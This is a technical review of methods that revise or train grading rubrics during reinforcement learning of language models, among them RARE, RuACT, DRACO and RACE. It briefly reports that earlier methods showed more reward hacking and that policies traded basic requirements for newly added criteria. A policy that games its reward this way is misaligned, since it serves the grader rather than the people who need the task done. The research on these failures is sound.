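On BiGGen Bench, RARE almost doubled the gain from static training. Finer scoring could explain part of this improvement. The judge had to award all or none of the points for each original criterion, but could also award any whole number in between for the replacements. This alone lets the judge separate more answers. A control that added partial credit to the saturated criteria without changing their content would isolate this effect. The WritingBench gain of 0.08 is weak evidence because it comes from a single run of each method.

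### Looking for flaws or for qualities

A quality-seeking criterion gives full credit when a script fully achieves something desirable. A flaw-seeking criterion gives full credit when a script lacks a particular flaw, and fewer points the worse the flaw is. Tian and colleagues argue that targeting a flaw leaves the policy free to fix it in any way that suits the query.

In one flaw-seeking run per type of video, RARE revised rubrics 3,336 times, on almost a third of all visits to a query. In 80.0 percent of these revisions, at least one of the eight scripts lost points on the new criteria, which reopened headroom. In 78.2 percent, the revision also restored variance, so the scripts no longer all tied on the replaced part of the rubric. The small difference comes from revisions that lowered all eight scores equally. In the other 20 percent, every script already met the new criteria, so the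 revision did not help that update.

| Replacements | Reopened headroom | Restored variance | Saturated again | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 80.0% | 78.2% | 24.5% | 75.80 |
| Both | 77.9% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.63 |
| Qualities | 68.5% | 67.5% | 34.1% | 73.96 |

Tian and colleagues measured how often new criteria saturated again by tracking those that had restored room for improvement in the first pass and were reused unchanged in the second. In the second pass, all eight responses received full credit on 207 of the 846 flaw-seeking criteria. The measure covers only one later pass, so it doesn't show how long the rest would have lasted before saturating.

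The versions were separate training runs, so their policies had written different scripts by the time of each revision. In 1,371 revisions from the mixed version, GPT-5.4 wrote both kinds of criteria for the same eight scripts, which allows a better comparison. The flaw-seeking criteria reopened headroom 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the others, and produced scores with 19.4 percent higher variance.

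Many criteria can be worded as either a strength or a flaw. "The ending explains the clues" and "the ending leaves clues unexplained" describe much the same difference. The instruction to look for flaws may therefore matter mainly because it changes what GPT-5.4 identifies. When asked for a strength, it can name something that every competent script already has, but a flaw it observes must occur in at least one script. Mahmoud and colleagues found that static rubrics gave nearly all their weight to including content, and flaw-seeking criteria may also counter that tendency.

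Yang and colleagues' results with POW3R suggest that a larger spread in scores does not prove that a criterion is better. RARE checks that a replacement has the right form but not that it favours the better scripts. GPT-5.4 names the better scripts before it writes the criterion, so a developer could compare its ranking with the judge's scores and discard a replacement when the two differ.

### Two evolving methods that did worse than static rubrics

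Tian and colleagues also adapted RLER and an older method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), to script writing. In MPO, which Kim and colleagues introduced, a model periodically analyzes scored answers and merges its suggestions into one shared rubric. RLER and MPO both scored below the static rubric of the same type.

| Training | Average score | Coverage, 2D | Coverage, 3D or stop-motion | Coverage, live action |
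|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rubric for each query | 71.98 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Adapted RLER | 70.37 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 83.5 |
| Static shared rubric | 72.81 | 92.6 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| Adapted MPO | 71.61 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 |

The losses varied by type. RLER was 3.3 points below its static counterpart in 2D animation and 1.8 below in live action, but 0.3 above it in 3D and stop-motion. MPO lost 2.8 points in 2D animation and less than one point in each of the other types.

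Coverage scores, which measure whether a script contains what the user requested, fell by 12 to 16 points in four of the six comparisons. Coverage is one of twelve metrics but accounts for more than half of RLER's total loss in live action. The policies seem to have optimized for the newer criteria at the expense of basic requirements.

This is surprising for RLER, which never deletes the initial criteria. But those criteria can still lose influence when others are added. In the adapted version, up to five new criteria and five from an earlier visit count alongside the three to eight initial ones. If they all carry similar points, score differences on the added criteria can easily outweigh the points lost for a missing element. RARE, by contrast, changes at most three criteria per visit and never increases the number of points. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example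 by capping the total weight of RLER's additions.

The adaptation also removed conditions that may have helped RLER. DR Tulu's rubric writer could turn facts from the policy's searches into criteria, but a ghost story provides no comparable facts. DR Tulu also had supervised training before thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that evolving criteria had an advantage of up to 2 points, which widened during a 2,500-step comparison. The script policies trained for only 94 to 132 steps and saw each query twice, so RLER could reuse a criterion from its pool only once.

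MPO's original setting differed even more. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write essays and revised the rubric 40 times, compared with five here. Having fewer revisions probably isn't decisive by itself, because they found that most meaningful changes came in the first five to ten. They also used an older algorithm, PPO, and let the maximum score grow with the rubric, which they say amplified the reward. GRPO cancels such growth when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

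In that setting, MPO helped. With the largest models as judge and reviser, the policy earned a rating of 1,244 in head-to-head comparisons, against 1,111 for one trained with the initial prompt. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 133-point gap means winning about two thirds of comparisons. MPO also beat a prompt that people had refined over more than 60 training runs. But these baselines were fixed scoring prompts, whereas the baseline in the script experiment was a set of rubrics that a strong model had written after studying the policy's own answers. MPO may have had less room to improve on those rubrics.

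The original results and the script results are therefore compatible, and neither the methods nor the adaptation is fully at fault. The script experiment shows that revising a rubric is not enough to help, since GPT-5.4 wrote the revisions for all the methods and only RARE's helped on average. This also weakens the suspicion about GPT-5.4 as the test grader, because scripts trained on its revisions did not automatically score well.

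Evidence from other laboratories is limited. Li and colleagues also used RLER as a baseline, on writing and roleplay, and their own system outperformed it. They report that the earlier methods they tested showed more reward hacking and uneven gains in roleplay. Like Tian and colleagues, they compared their own method with someone else's, and developers usually tune their own more carefully.

### Whether a satisfied criterion should stay

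Once RARE replaces the coverage criterion in the ghost-story rubric, a later script can omit a required element without losing points for the omission. Tian and colleagues checked whether policies stop meeting requirements after the criteria for them are replaced. They took 940 revisions from the first pass and had the policy write eight new scripts for each query at the end of that pass, then eight more at the end of training. They scored all the scripts on both the old and new criteria.

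| Scripts | At least one of eight falls short on old criteria | At least one of eight falls short on new criteria | Scripts with full credit on old criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the revision | 0% | 73.2% | 100% |
| End of first pass | 44.0% | 53.4% | 86.6% |
| End of training | 33.7% | 43.4% | 90.4% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the policy still largely meets the old requirements. About nine in ten scripts meet them, and that share rises during the second pass. There was also no general loss of coverage on the fixed test. Compared with static training, coverage was higher for both kinds of animation and 1.2 points lower for live action.

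Many of the replaced criteria were still useful. At the end of the first pass, the old criteria would have separated or marked down some of the new scripts in 44 percent of cases, only nine percentage points less often than their replacements. This could happen even if the policy forgot nothing, because a criterion can look saturated by chance. If the policy misses a requirement in one script out of ten, eight independent scripts will all meet it 43 percent of the time, and RARE will treat the criterion as saturated. Such mistakes are rarer with larger groups. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scripts, 13.2 percent of the apparent cases of saturation did not hold across all eight.

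The static policy has no comparable score on the old criteria, so it is unclear whether continued checking would have kept more than 90 percent of the scripts fully compliant. The test also lasted only two passes, and small lapses on unchecked requirements would have more time to accumulate over a run as long as DR Tulu's.

For the current update, replacing a saturated criterion has no advantage over keeping it and adding the new one. The saturated criterion adds the same amount to every response's score, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the larger maximum score. Replacement does keep the rubric from growing, and a longer rubric takes longer to check and may be harder for the judge to apply accurately.

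Other systems keep at least some old requirements. AMARIS, by Wu and colleagues, keeps a set of anchor criteria fixed and allows revisions to the rest. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps its base criteria and adds others drawn from the policy's current answers. *RuACT* (2026) keeps the saturated criterion but splits its weight with up to three finer ones, so the original requirement still counts and the total weight does not increase. Tian and colleagues did not compare RARE with a version that keeps old criteria. A safeguard that needs less compute would be to have the judge recheck retired criteria every few visits and restore any that some responses have begun to fail.

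## RuACT and DRACO: finer criteria for strong responses and long agent tasks

RARE doesn't change a criterion that every answer fails, because the policy may still learn to meet it. In *RuACT*, researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei show that the policy often doesn't learn to meet such criteria without help. Their method teaches the policy to meet the criteria that every answer fails and splits those that every answer meets into finer ones.

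### What eight answers reveal about a criterion

The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge checks them against the rubric. A criterion is unreachable if none of the eight meets it, saturated if all of them do, and informative if only some do. The researchers recorded 122,768 criterion checks while training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts. The criterion was unreachable in 25.19 percent of these checks and saturated in 35.69 percent, so about three in five had no effect on the update. Three quarters of the response groups had both unreachable and saturated criteria.

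The researchers then used the untrained model to find out what each kind of criterion lacks. A separate judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on each criterion without seeing the original verdicts. The scores varied for 71 percent of saturated criteria and 29 percent of unreachable ones. This test counts any difference, however small, so some of the variation may be noise, such as the judge giving 0.80 and 0.85 to equally good answers.

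Drawing more samples seldom produced an answer that met an unreachable criterion. At least one of 32 new answers met the criterion in 17 percent of cases, and at least one of 64 did in 21 percent. On a sample of 100 unreachable criteria, ordinary answers met the criterion 1.13 percent of the time. If every criterion had that same chance, 64 answers would meet about half of them rather than 21 percent. The policy therefore seems to meet a few of these criteria occasionally and most of them almost never.

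Putting the criterion into the prompt raised the rate from 1.13 to 91.25 percent, while general instructions raised it only to 3.38 percent. The researchers conclude that the policy can produce the missing behavior but rarely does so unprompted. This overstates the policy's ability when the criterion contains the answer. For example, one criterion requires the response to identify a disease's inheritance pattern as X-linked recessive, and a model that reads this in its prompt doesn't have to work it out.

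### Teaching the policy what every answer lacks

*RuACT* turns unreachable criteria into an extra training signal:

1. It adds up to three of them, those with the largest weights, to the prompt. A frozen copy of the policy then writes one guided answer.
2. The judge scores the guided answer on the whole original rubric. Teaching continues only if it beats all eight ordinary answers.
3. The frozen copy, which still has the criteria in its prompt, computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in the best ordinary answer.
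4. Training pulls the policy's own probabilities, computed without the criteria, towards those of the copy.

The loss for the last step is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the copy's probability distribution at position *t*, $p_t$ is the policy's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. The policy never imitates the guided answer directly, and it has to meet the criteria later without seeing them.

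The guided answer won in 44.86 percent of 10,780 comparisons. Requiring it to win prevents the policy from learning to meet one criterion while getting worse on others. In a version that only taught unreachable criteria, removing this requirement left the score on the training dataset's test questions unchanged but lowered the HealthBench score from 38.57 to 37.45 percent.

The researchers also followed 931 initially unreachable criteria through training. They counted a criterion as recovered if at least one of eight unguided answers met it. By step 200, ordinary GRPO had recovered 35.02 percent of the criteria, teaching alone 38.78 percent, and the full method 42.86 percent. Leaving such criteria in the rubric is therefore worthwhile even without teaching, though most remained unreachable under all three methods.

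All 931 criteria came from training prompts, so the policy may have memorized some of the missing facts. But on the test prompts, the share of criteria that remained unreachable was also 1.93 percentage points lower with the full method than with GRPO. If a quarter of the test criteria were unreachable at the start, as in training, the difference is about 8 percent of those criteria, close to the gain on the training prompts.

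*CriPO* (2026) had already used unmet criteria to teach the policy in a similar way, but it kept its rubrics fixed. It warns in its limitations section that criteria useful early in training may become less useful later.

### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

For a saturated criterion, the parent, a separate model proposes up to five child criteria that ask for finer details. It sees the prompt and the parent but none of the answers. The judge then checks the eight answers against the children, and *RuACT* keeps up to three on which the answers differ. Parent and children share the parent's original weight, so answer *i* earns

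$$\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\left[(1-\lambda)\,c_{ij} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{m} c_{ijh}\right]$$

for parent *j*. Here $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on the parent, $c_{ijh}$ is the verdict on child *h*, *m* is the number of children, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. RuACT sorts the criteria again for every response group, so a parent regains its full weight as soon as one answer fails it.

On new answers from the untrained model, child criteria raised the average contrast between verdicts from 0.053 for the parent criterion alone to 0.365. The parent's contrast was slightly above zero because some criteria had looked saturated only by chance.

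In one example, the user asks which muscles are used to breathe out. The parent criterion requires the answer to explain that the abdominal muscles contract to raise pressure in the abdomen, and all eight answers meet it. Each child criterion covers one muscle. Two answers get credit for the external oblique, four for the internal oblique and four for the transversus abdominis. In the next table, the parent has a weight of 1 and the answers are assumed to tie on everything else.

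| Number of answers | Children met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.96 |

The excerpts printed with this example suggest that much of the contrast comes from judge error. Two of the four lowest-scoring answers say that the transversus contracts to increase abdominal pressure and helps expel air. The judge gave them no credit for that muscle but credited another answer for almost the same sentence. It also treated nearly identical statements about the internal oblique differently. Each of the eight answers received the same verdict on both muscles, so the same difference counts twice.

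In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had already split broad criteria, with safeguards against both problems. They discard a child criterion if it favors a weak model's answers over a stronger model's, and they reduce the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. With the resulting rubrics, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 73.3 percent of the time on JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, compared with 55.6 percent without a rubric. RuACT's filter checks only whether the answers differ on a child criterion, not which answers score higher.

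### Results in medicine and science

*RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on medical prompts from RaR-Medicine or scientific prompts from RaR-Science. Each dataset has separate questions for testing. The table shows test scores in percent.

| Training | RaR-Medicine | HealthBench | RaR-Science | ResearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.38 | 35.45 | 66.16 | 59.16 | 52.79 |
| GRPO | 53.55 | 37.62 | 70.08 | 64.82 | 56.52 |
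| Teaching only | 55.15 | 38.57 | 70.53 | 66.12 | 57.59 |
| Splitting only | 55.50 | 38.77 | 70.47 | 64.62 | 57.34 |
| RuACT | 56.34 | 40.12 | 70.59 | 69.44 | 59.12 |

RuACT's average is 2.60 points above GRPO's, or 2.67 points with a second judge. Almost half of the lead comes from ResearchQA, where the full method gained 4.62 points. Teaching alone gained 1.30 points there and splitting alone lost 0.20, so the combined gain is surprisingly large. The researchers trained with one random seed, so part of that gain may be chance.

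In medicine, a simpler method did almost as well as RuACT. It discards groups in which every response has the same total score and samples other prompts instead. This raised the average of the two medical tests from 45.59 to 47.78, and RuACT raised it to 48.23, so most of the gain did not require new criteria. The two methods could also be combined, since RuACT changes individual criteria within groups whose totals still differ.

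### New criteria for each group of attempts

In agent tasks, the policy takes a long series of actions and can fail in more ways than a general rubric can list. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated environment where a model operates nine apps by writing code. AppWorld has programs that test whether a task succeeded, but DRACO used them only for evaluation and took its training reward from GPT-5.4 alone.

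The policy makes six attempts at each task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria from the task description, then reads each attempt and adds criteria for what went wrong in it. It merges all of these into one list and marks each attempt as pass, fail or not applicable on every criterion. DRACO then removes the criteria that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes *p* of the remaining criteria and fails *f*, its reward is

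$$R = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

Removing a criterion that all attempts pass leaves the advantages unchanged when every criterion applies to every attempt, because that criterion cancels out. The removal makes a difference when some criteria apply only to some attempts, and when DRACO assigns credit to individual steps.

When GPT-5.4 merges the list of criteria, it sees all six attempts and has instructions to drop any criterion they would all pass. But in a check of 175 groups, only 46.5 percent of the criteria it kept had at least one failing attempt. In RuACT, where the writer did not see the answers, all eight answers received the same verdict on 64.10 percent of the proposed child criteria. Neither writer could reliably predict which criteria would distinguish the answers, so a system has to check the actual verdicts.

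For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues built a static rubric of 21 criteria from 720 attempts by the untrained policy. These criteria have to suit all 90 training tasks, so they cover general requirements such as fetching complete data and not exposing passwords. In DRACO, 84.4 percent of the criteria appeared for only one task. For example, when the task was to follow all artists of indie songs in the user's playlists, one criterion required the agent to use only the user's own playlists.

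### Credit for individual steps

An ordinary GRPO update gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it also reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt. To avoid this, DRACO has GPT-5.4 name the steps responsible for each verdict. The quality $Q_s$ of step *s* is the share of passes among the criteria that name it, and steps that no criterion names get the average. The step's weight $v_s$ is $Q_s$ if the attempt's advantage *A* is positive or zero, and $1 - Q_s$ if it is negative. Each token in the step then gets the advantage

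$$a_s = A\,\frac{N v_s}{n_s \sum_u v_u}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of tokens in the step and *N* is the number in all steps together. The attempt's total influence stays the same, but good steps receive more of the credit and bad steps more of the blame.

In one example from training, an attempt passed two criteria and failed three, but it still had a positive advantage because the other attempts did worse. The first two of its seven steps had a quality of 1 and two later steps had a quality of one third, so each of the first two received three times as much credit as either of the later ones.

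Step credit can distinguish between steps only if an attempt has both passes and failures. With the static rubric, the share of attempts where it could not do so rose from 23.6 percent in the first ten training steps to 91.9 percent in the last quarter of training. With DRACO, it rose from 29.7 to 56.5 percent. Saturation therefore removes information about single actions as well as about differences between attempts.

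Gandhi and colleagues state that the update is then exactly that of ordinary GRPO. But when all the weights are equal, their formula gives every step an equal share of the influence, so tokens in short steps still receive larger updates than tokens in long ones.

### Why a lower reward can come with a better agent

With the static rubric, the agent's pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps and stayed there. It averaged 94.8 and 95.8 percent in the two static runs. With dynamic criteria, the pass rate averaged 66.9 percent without step credit and 74.2 percent with it.

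These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which agent is better. The dynamic criteria are harder because GPT-5.4 looks for faults in the current attempts. As the agent improves, the criteria target its remaining faults, so the pass rate can stay level. Gandhi and colleagues scored the DRACO attempts on the static criteria, which that agent had never trained on, and the attempts passed 91.3 percent.

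AppWorld's own tests allow a fairer comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B in percent. The challenge tasks involve unfamiliar apps. τ-bench simulates customer service at a bank, and none of the agents trained on it. A scenario is a set of related tasks that counts as a success only if the agent completes all of them.

| Training | Normal tasks | Normal scenarios | Challenge tasks | Challenge scenarios | τ-bench |
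|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 41.1 | 49.7 | 30.2 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's tests as reward | 80.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 38.3 | 17.6 |
| Static rubric | 81.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| Static rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 39.2 | 18.7 |
| Dynamic criteria | 82.1 | 64.9 | 59.3 | 40.6 | 19.7 |
| DRACO (dynamic criteria, step credit) | 85.3 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 40.7 | 20.4 |

On all three benchmarks, DRACO completed more tasks than any other version in the table, despite its lower training reward. Much of the improvement on normal tasks was in reliability. The share of tasks on which all three test runs succeeded rose by 25.2 points over the untrained model, while the share with at least one success rose by only 3.9 points.

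Dynamic criteria alone did much less. Compared with the static rubric, they added 1.0 point on normal tasks and lost 1.2 on challenge tasks. So keeping the reward from saturating was not enough. The only gain that stands out, five points on normal tasks, came when the new criteria were also used to assign credit to individual steps. Gandhi and colleagues don't measure the variation between training runs, so small differences in the table could be chance.

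Results also depended on the judge. When the policy wrote and applied the criteria itself, its success rate on normal tasks was 81.1 percent, no better than with the static rubric and GPT-5.4. Its 21.1 percent on τ-bench, however, was slightly above DRACO's result with GPT-5.4. In a separate test with a simpler version of this setup, the policy marked as passed 30.4 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed. It also became more lenient during training, and a lenient judge makes criteria look saturated too early.

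### Distinguishing quality from trifles

Reward models can give equally good answers different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two trained reward models score answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8, ranking above Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that score differences help training when they reflect differences in usefulness and otherwise harm it, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model happens to score highly.

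They recommend grouping similar scores together, and DRACO cites their work for its coarse verdicts. But coarse verdicts don't help if the criterion itself is trivial. If four replies about chest pain all give sound advice and a child criterion requires the emergency number to be in bold, a pass/fail verdict separates them as sharply as if some had failed to advise calling an ambulance.

*RuACT* directly tests whether its distinctions track quality. On 2,400 new answers, the researchers compared the order of the rewards with a separate judge's blind ratings. A tie in the reward counted as half right, so a reward that never separated answers would score 50 percent.

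| Criteria | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parents only | 65.92% | 57.74% |
| With children | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With shuffled children | 90.44% | 53.62% |

The shuffled children separated the most pairs but agreed least with the judge, so separating more pairs does not by itself show that a reward is better. The real children improved agreement only slightly. Because ties count as half right, the figures imply that the reward correctly ranked roughly 62 percent of the pairs it separated, both with and without children. The real children thus let the reward separate more pairs at about the same accuracy, which was not far above chance and was measured against another language model.

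The evidence for DRACO is more independent because AppWorld checks task completion with programs rather than a language model's judgment, and these checks confirm that the trained agent completes more tasks. It is also less direct, because the checks don't show which criteria contributed. When an attempt has largely succeeded, DRACO instructs GPT-5.4 to look harder for subtle shortfalls, such as an unnecessary detour. Late in training, this could produce criteria that have no bearing on success.

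Gandhi and colleagues write that checking the criteria would require human raters because tasks without a verifier offer no independent signal. But AppWorld's tests could do part of this checking. After training, a developer could compare attempts from the same group and count how often the one with the higher rubric score also passed the tests. Comparing early and late training steps would show whether the criteria still tracked success once the model had stopped making obvious mistakes.

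## RACE: training the rubric writer when scores stop differing

The methods examined so far ask a language model to write new criteria but don't train it to write better ones. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, first as the policy, which answers prompts, and then as the rubric writer, switching roles every 50 steps. A much smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, is the judge throughout. RACE, the system of Chen and colleagues, keeps this arrangement but switches roles based on the scores instead of a fixed schedule.

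### How EvoLM trains a rubric writer

The rubric writer sees only the prompt, not the answers, and writes one rubric for it. The judge reads the rubric and gives each answer an overall rating between 0 and 1. To train the writer, Li and colleagues need pairs of answers in which one is better. They take one answer from the current policy and one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and count the later answer as better. The model then writes eight rubrics for the prompt, and each rubric earns

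$$R = 0.7\,\bigl(J(a^+) - J(a^-)\bigr) + 0.3\,F$$

Here $J(a^+)$ and $J(a^-)$ are the judge's ratings of the later and earlier answers under that rubric, and *F* is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. If the judge rates the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.6 under a rubric with a valid format, that rubric's reward is 0.51. GRPO then reinforces the rubrics whose rewards are above the average of the eight.

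This reward favors criteria that a weak judge can check. One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the writer's rubric gives equal weight to five steps, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly. After training, it puts 80 percent of the weight on a criterion that states the answer, 144, so the judge only has to look for that number. But the writer has to work out the answer itself, and if it makes a mistake, the rubric will reward wrong answers.

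On twelve benchmarks, the policy averaged 67.5 percent with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7 percent with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The average was 68.3 percent when Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, and 69.3 percent when they alternated between training the writer and training the policy.

### How often scores were identical on a fixed schedule

Chen and colleagues reran this scheme and checked it at five points in training. Each time, they had the policy answer the same 100 prompts and counted the response groups whose answers all received the same score.

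| Training step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

Advantage collapse stayed between 27 and 32 percent until step 800, then rose to 44 percent. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

The rise rests on a single measurement of 100 prompts, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The share of valid rubrics also fell between steps 800 and 1,000, and a malformed rubric may produce equal scores for reasons unrelated to the policy's progress. Invalid rubrics can't fully explain the rise, because at step 200 even fewer rubrics were valid and collapse was less common. But the rerun seems to have gone worse than the original. Li and colleagues report 99 percent valid rubrics at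 step 1,000, and only 0.3 percent of their criteria were bare labels such as "Flow and Coherence", compared with 12 percent in the rerun.

EvoLM also handles collapsed groups by discarding them and sampling more prompts until it has 64 groups with differing scores. Each update therefore gets a full batch, but filling it takes about 88 prompts at a collapse rate of 27 percent and about 114 at 44 percent. The policy still gets no training on the discarded prompts.

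### Separating failed rubrics from repetitive answers

RACE uses some of the discarded groups to train the rubric writer. While the model is working as the policy, RACE sorts the eight answers to each prompt as follows:

1. It checks whether the scores differ enough. At the start of training, a group fails this check if the standard deviation is at most 0.03 or if at least 70 percent of the possible pairs of answers tie.
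2. If a group fails, RACE measures how varied the answers are. It counts how many of their three-word sequences are distinct, and uses a separate model to estimate how far apart the answers are in meaning. If both measures are low, it leaves the group out of training.
3. If the answers are varied, RACE attributes the equal scores to the rubric. It leaves the group out of the policy update but stores the prompt with its highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a pool of up to 2,048 entries.
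4. Groups that pass the first check train the policy with GRPO as usual.

The first step also excludes some groups that are not complete ties. If seven answers tie and one scores lower, 21 of the 28 pairs tie (75 percent), so the group is excluded. This protects the policy from a possible judging error, but it also means that when only one reply about chest pain really does omit the ambulance, that reply goes unpenalized.

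RACE's test for repetitive answers may rarely detect them. Chen and colleagues list a threshold of 0.05 for the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. If the policy writes the same answer eight times, and no sequence recurs within that answer, the share is one eighth, or 0.125. Because this is above the threshold, RACE would classify even these copies as varied and store them as a rubric failure. No rubric can separate identical answers, so training the rubric writer on these entries would be wasted.

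### Deciding when to switch

RACE switches to rubric training when too many groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal. At each policy step *t*, it computes the share of the *N* groups in this state:

$$f_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,\text{std}(r_j) \le 0.06 \ \text{ and } \ \text{mean}(r_j) \ge \mu_{\text{sat}}\,\bigr]$$

Here $r_j$ is the list of scores in group *j*, $\mu_{\text{sat}}$ is a fixed threshold for a high average, and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The condition on the mean excludes groups in which every answer does badly. To avoid reacting to one unusual batch, RACE smooths the share over time:

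$$\hat f_t = \alpha f_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat f_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest batch counts. Rubric training begins when $\hat f_t$ reaches a threshold that starts at 0.40, or about 26 of the 64 groups in a batch. RACE returns to policy training when progress stalls, meaning that the average rubric reward over the last five steps is at most 0.005 higher than the average over the five before.

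RACE adjusts these thresholds during training. Chen and colleagues set target lengths of 25 steps for policy phases and 12 for rubric phases. If recent policy phases have run longer than 25 steps, RACE lowers the share of saturated groups needed for a switch. The scores still determine when a particular phase ends, but the adjustments pull the average length towards these targets.

Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that an improving policy saturates its rubrics sooner, but the changing threshold could also contribute to the drop. When phases run longer than the target, RACE lowers the threshold, which shortens later phases even if saturation is no faster. A run with a fixed threshold would show how much of the change came from the policy.

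RACE also adjusts the first check, aiming to exclude 20 percent of groups from policy updates. If the check excludes more, RACE narrows the definition of a failed group. But in its training run, 24.5 percent of groups had exactly equal scores, so RACE could not meet the target. The adjustment should therefore keep narrowing the definition until RACE excludes only groups with equal or almost equal scores. The group with seven ties and one lower score would then be used in policy updates again.

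### Rewarding rubrics that separate a stored pair

In a rubric phase, the model writes eight candidate rubrics for a stored prompt, again without seeing the answers. The judge rates the two stored answers under each candidate. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the difference between their ratings under the rubric that failed, and $m_i$ the difference under candidate *i*. The candidate's reward is

$$S_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_i}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

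where "clip" replaces values below −1 with −1 and values above 1 with 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.92 and 0.90. The old difference is only 0.02, so the formula divides by 0.05:

| Ratings under the new rubric | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.85 and 0.90 | −0.05 | −1 |

The minimum of 0.05 keeps the reward from being inflated when the failed rubric barely separated the answers. A candidate gets full reward once it separates the answers by as much as the failed rubric did or by 0.05, whichever is larger. Because of the upper limit, separating them further adds nothing, so a candidate needs only a modest improvement on any one pair. Even this was hard to achieve, since only 12.2 percent of rewards reached either limit. Rewards differed within 95.4 percent of the groups of candidate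 rubrics, so the writer nearly always had something to learn from.

When a rubric fails, RACE updates the model that writes rubrics rather than editing the rubric itself. That model writes a new rubric each time a prompt comes up in policy training. No criteria carry over from the previous rubric, so the policy may be graded on different requirements when it sees the same prompt again. RARE and RLER, in contrast, keep lists of criteria that a developer can inspect and correct.

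### Collapse at the top of the scale

Chen and colleagues analyzed 32,653 response groups from RACE's policy phases. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5 percent of the collapsed groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 percent. They conclude that groups collapse because the policy has learned to meet all the criteria.

However, every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4 percent of all groups, collapsed or not. About 31 percent of these high-scoring groups collapsed, compared with about 4 percent of the rest, so high scores are linked to collapse. But more than two thirds of the high-scoring groups still had some score differences to learn from.

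Training itself seems to have contributed little. Around step 50, every answer already scored at least 0.8 in 74.4 percent of groups, and 24.2 percent of groups had collapsed. By step 700, the figures were 75.8 and 22.4 percent. The untrained model may have handled many of these prompts well, and the judge may also have been too generous. Mahmoud and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model from the same family, gave undeserved credit in 37 percent of its verdicts on medical answers. Chen and colleagues did not have a stronger judge regrade the collapsed groups, so their scores don't show whether the policy met the criteria or the judge overlooked its failures.

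RACE kept the collapse rate between 22 and 29 percent. This is only slightly better than the EvoLM rerun for most of training, and clearly better at the rerun's final checkpoint. The rates also come from different prompts, with 100 fixed prompts for EvoLM and thousands of training groups for RACE.

Meanwhile, the average standard deviation of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064, so the new rubrics did not fully keep up with the policy. Judging errors therefore probably made up a growing share of each update.

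### Benchmark results

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with each method for 500 updates and compared the policies on eight benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. The second half of the table shows versions of RACE with one part changed.

| Training | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| Skywork, a reward model without rubrics | 63.5 |
| Static rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 70.1 |
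| Static rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 71.0 |
| EvoLM | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |
| RACE, failed groups also train the policy | 70.8 |
| RACE, rubric training on random pairs | 71.4 |
| RACE, phases of random length | 71.4 |
| RACE, phases of 50 steps | 71.3 |
| RACE, thresholds never adjusted | 72.1 |
| RACE, shorter target phases | 71.4 |
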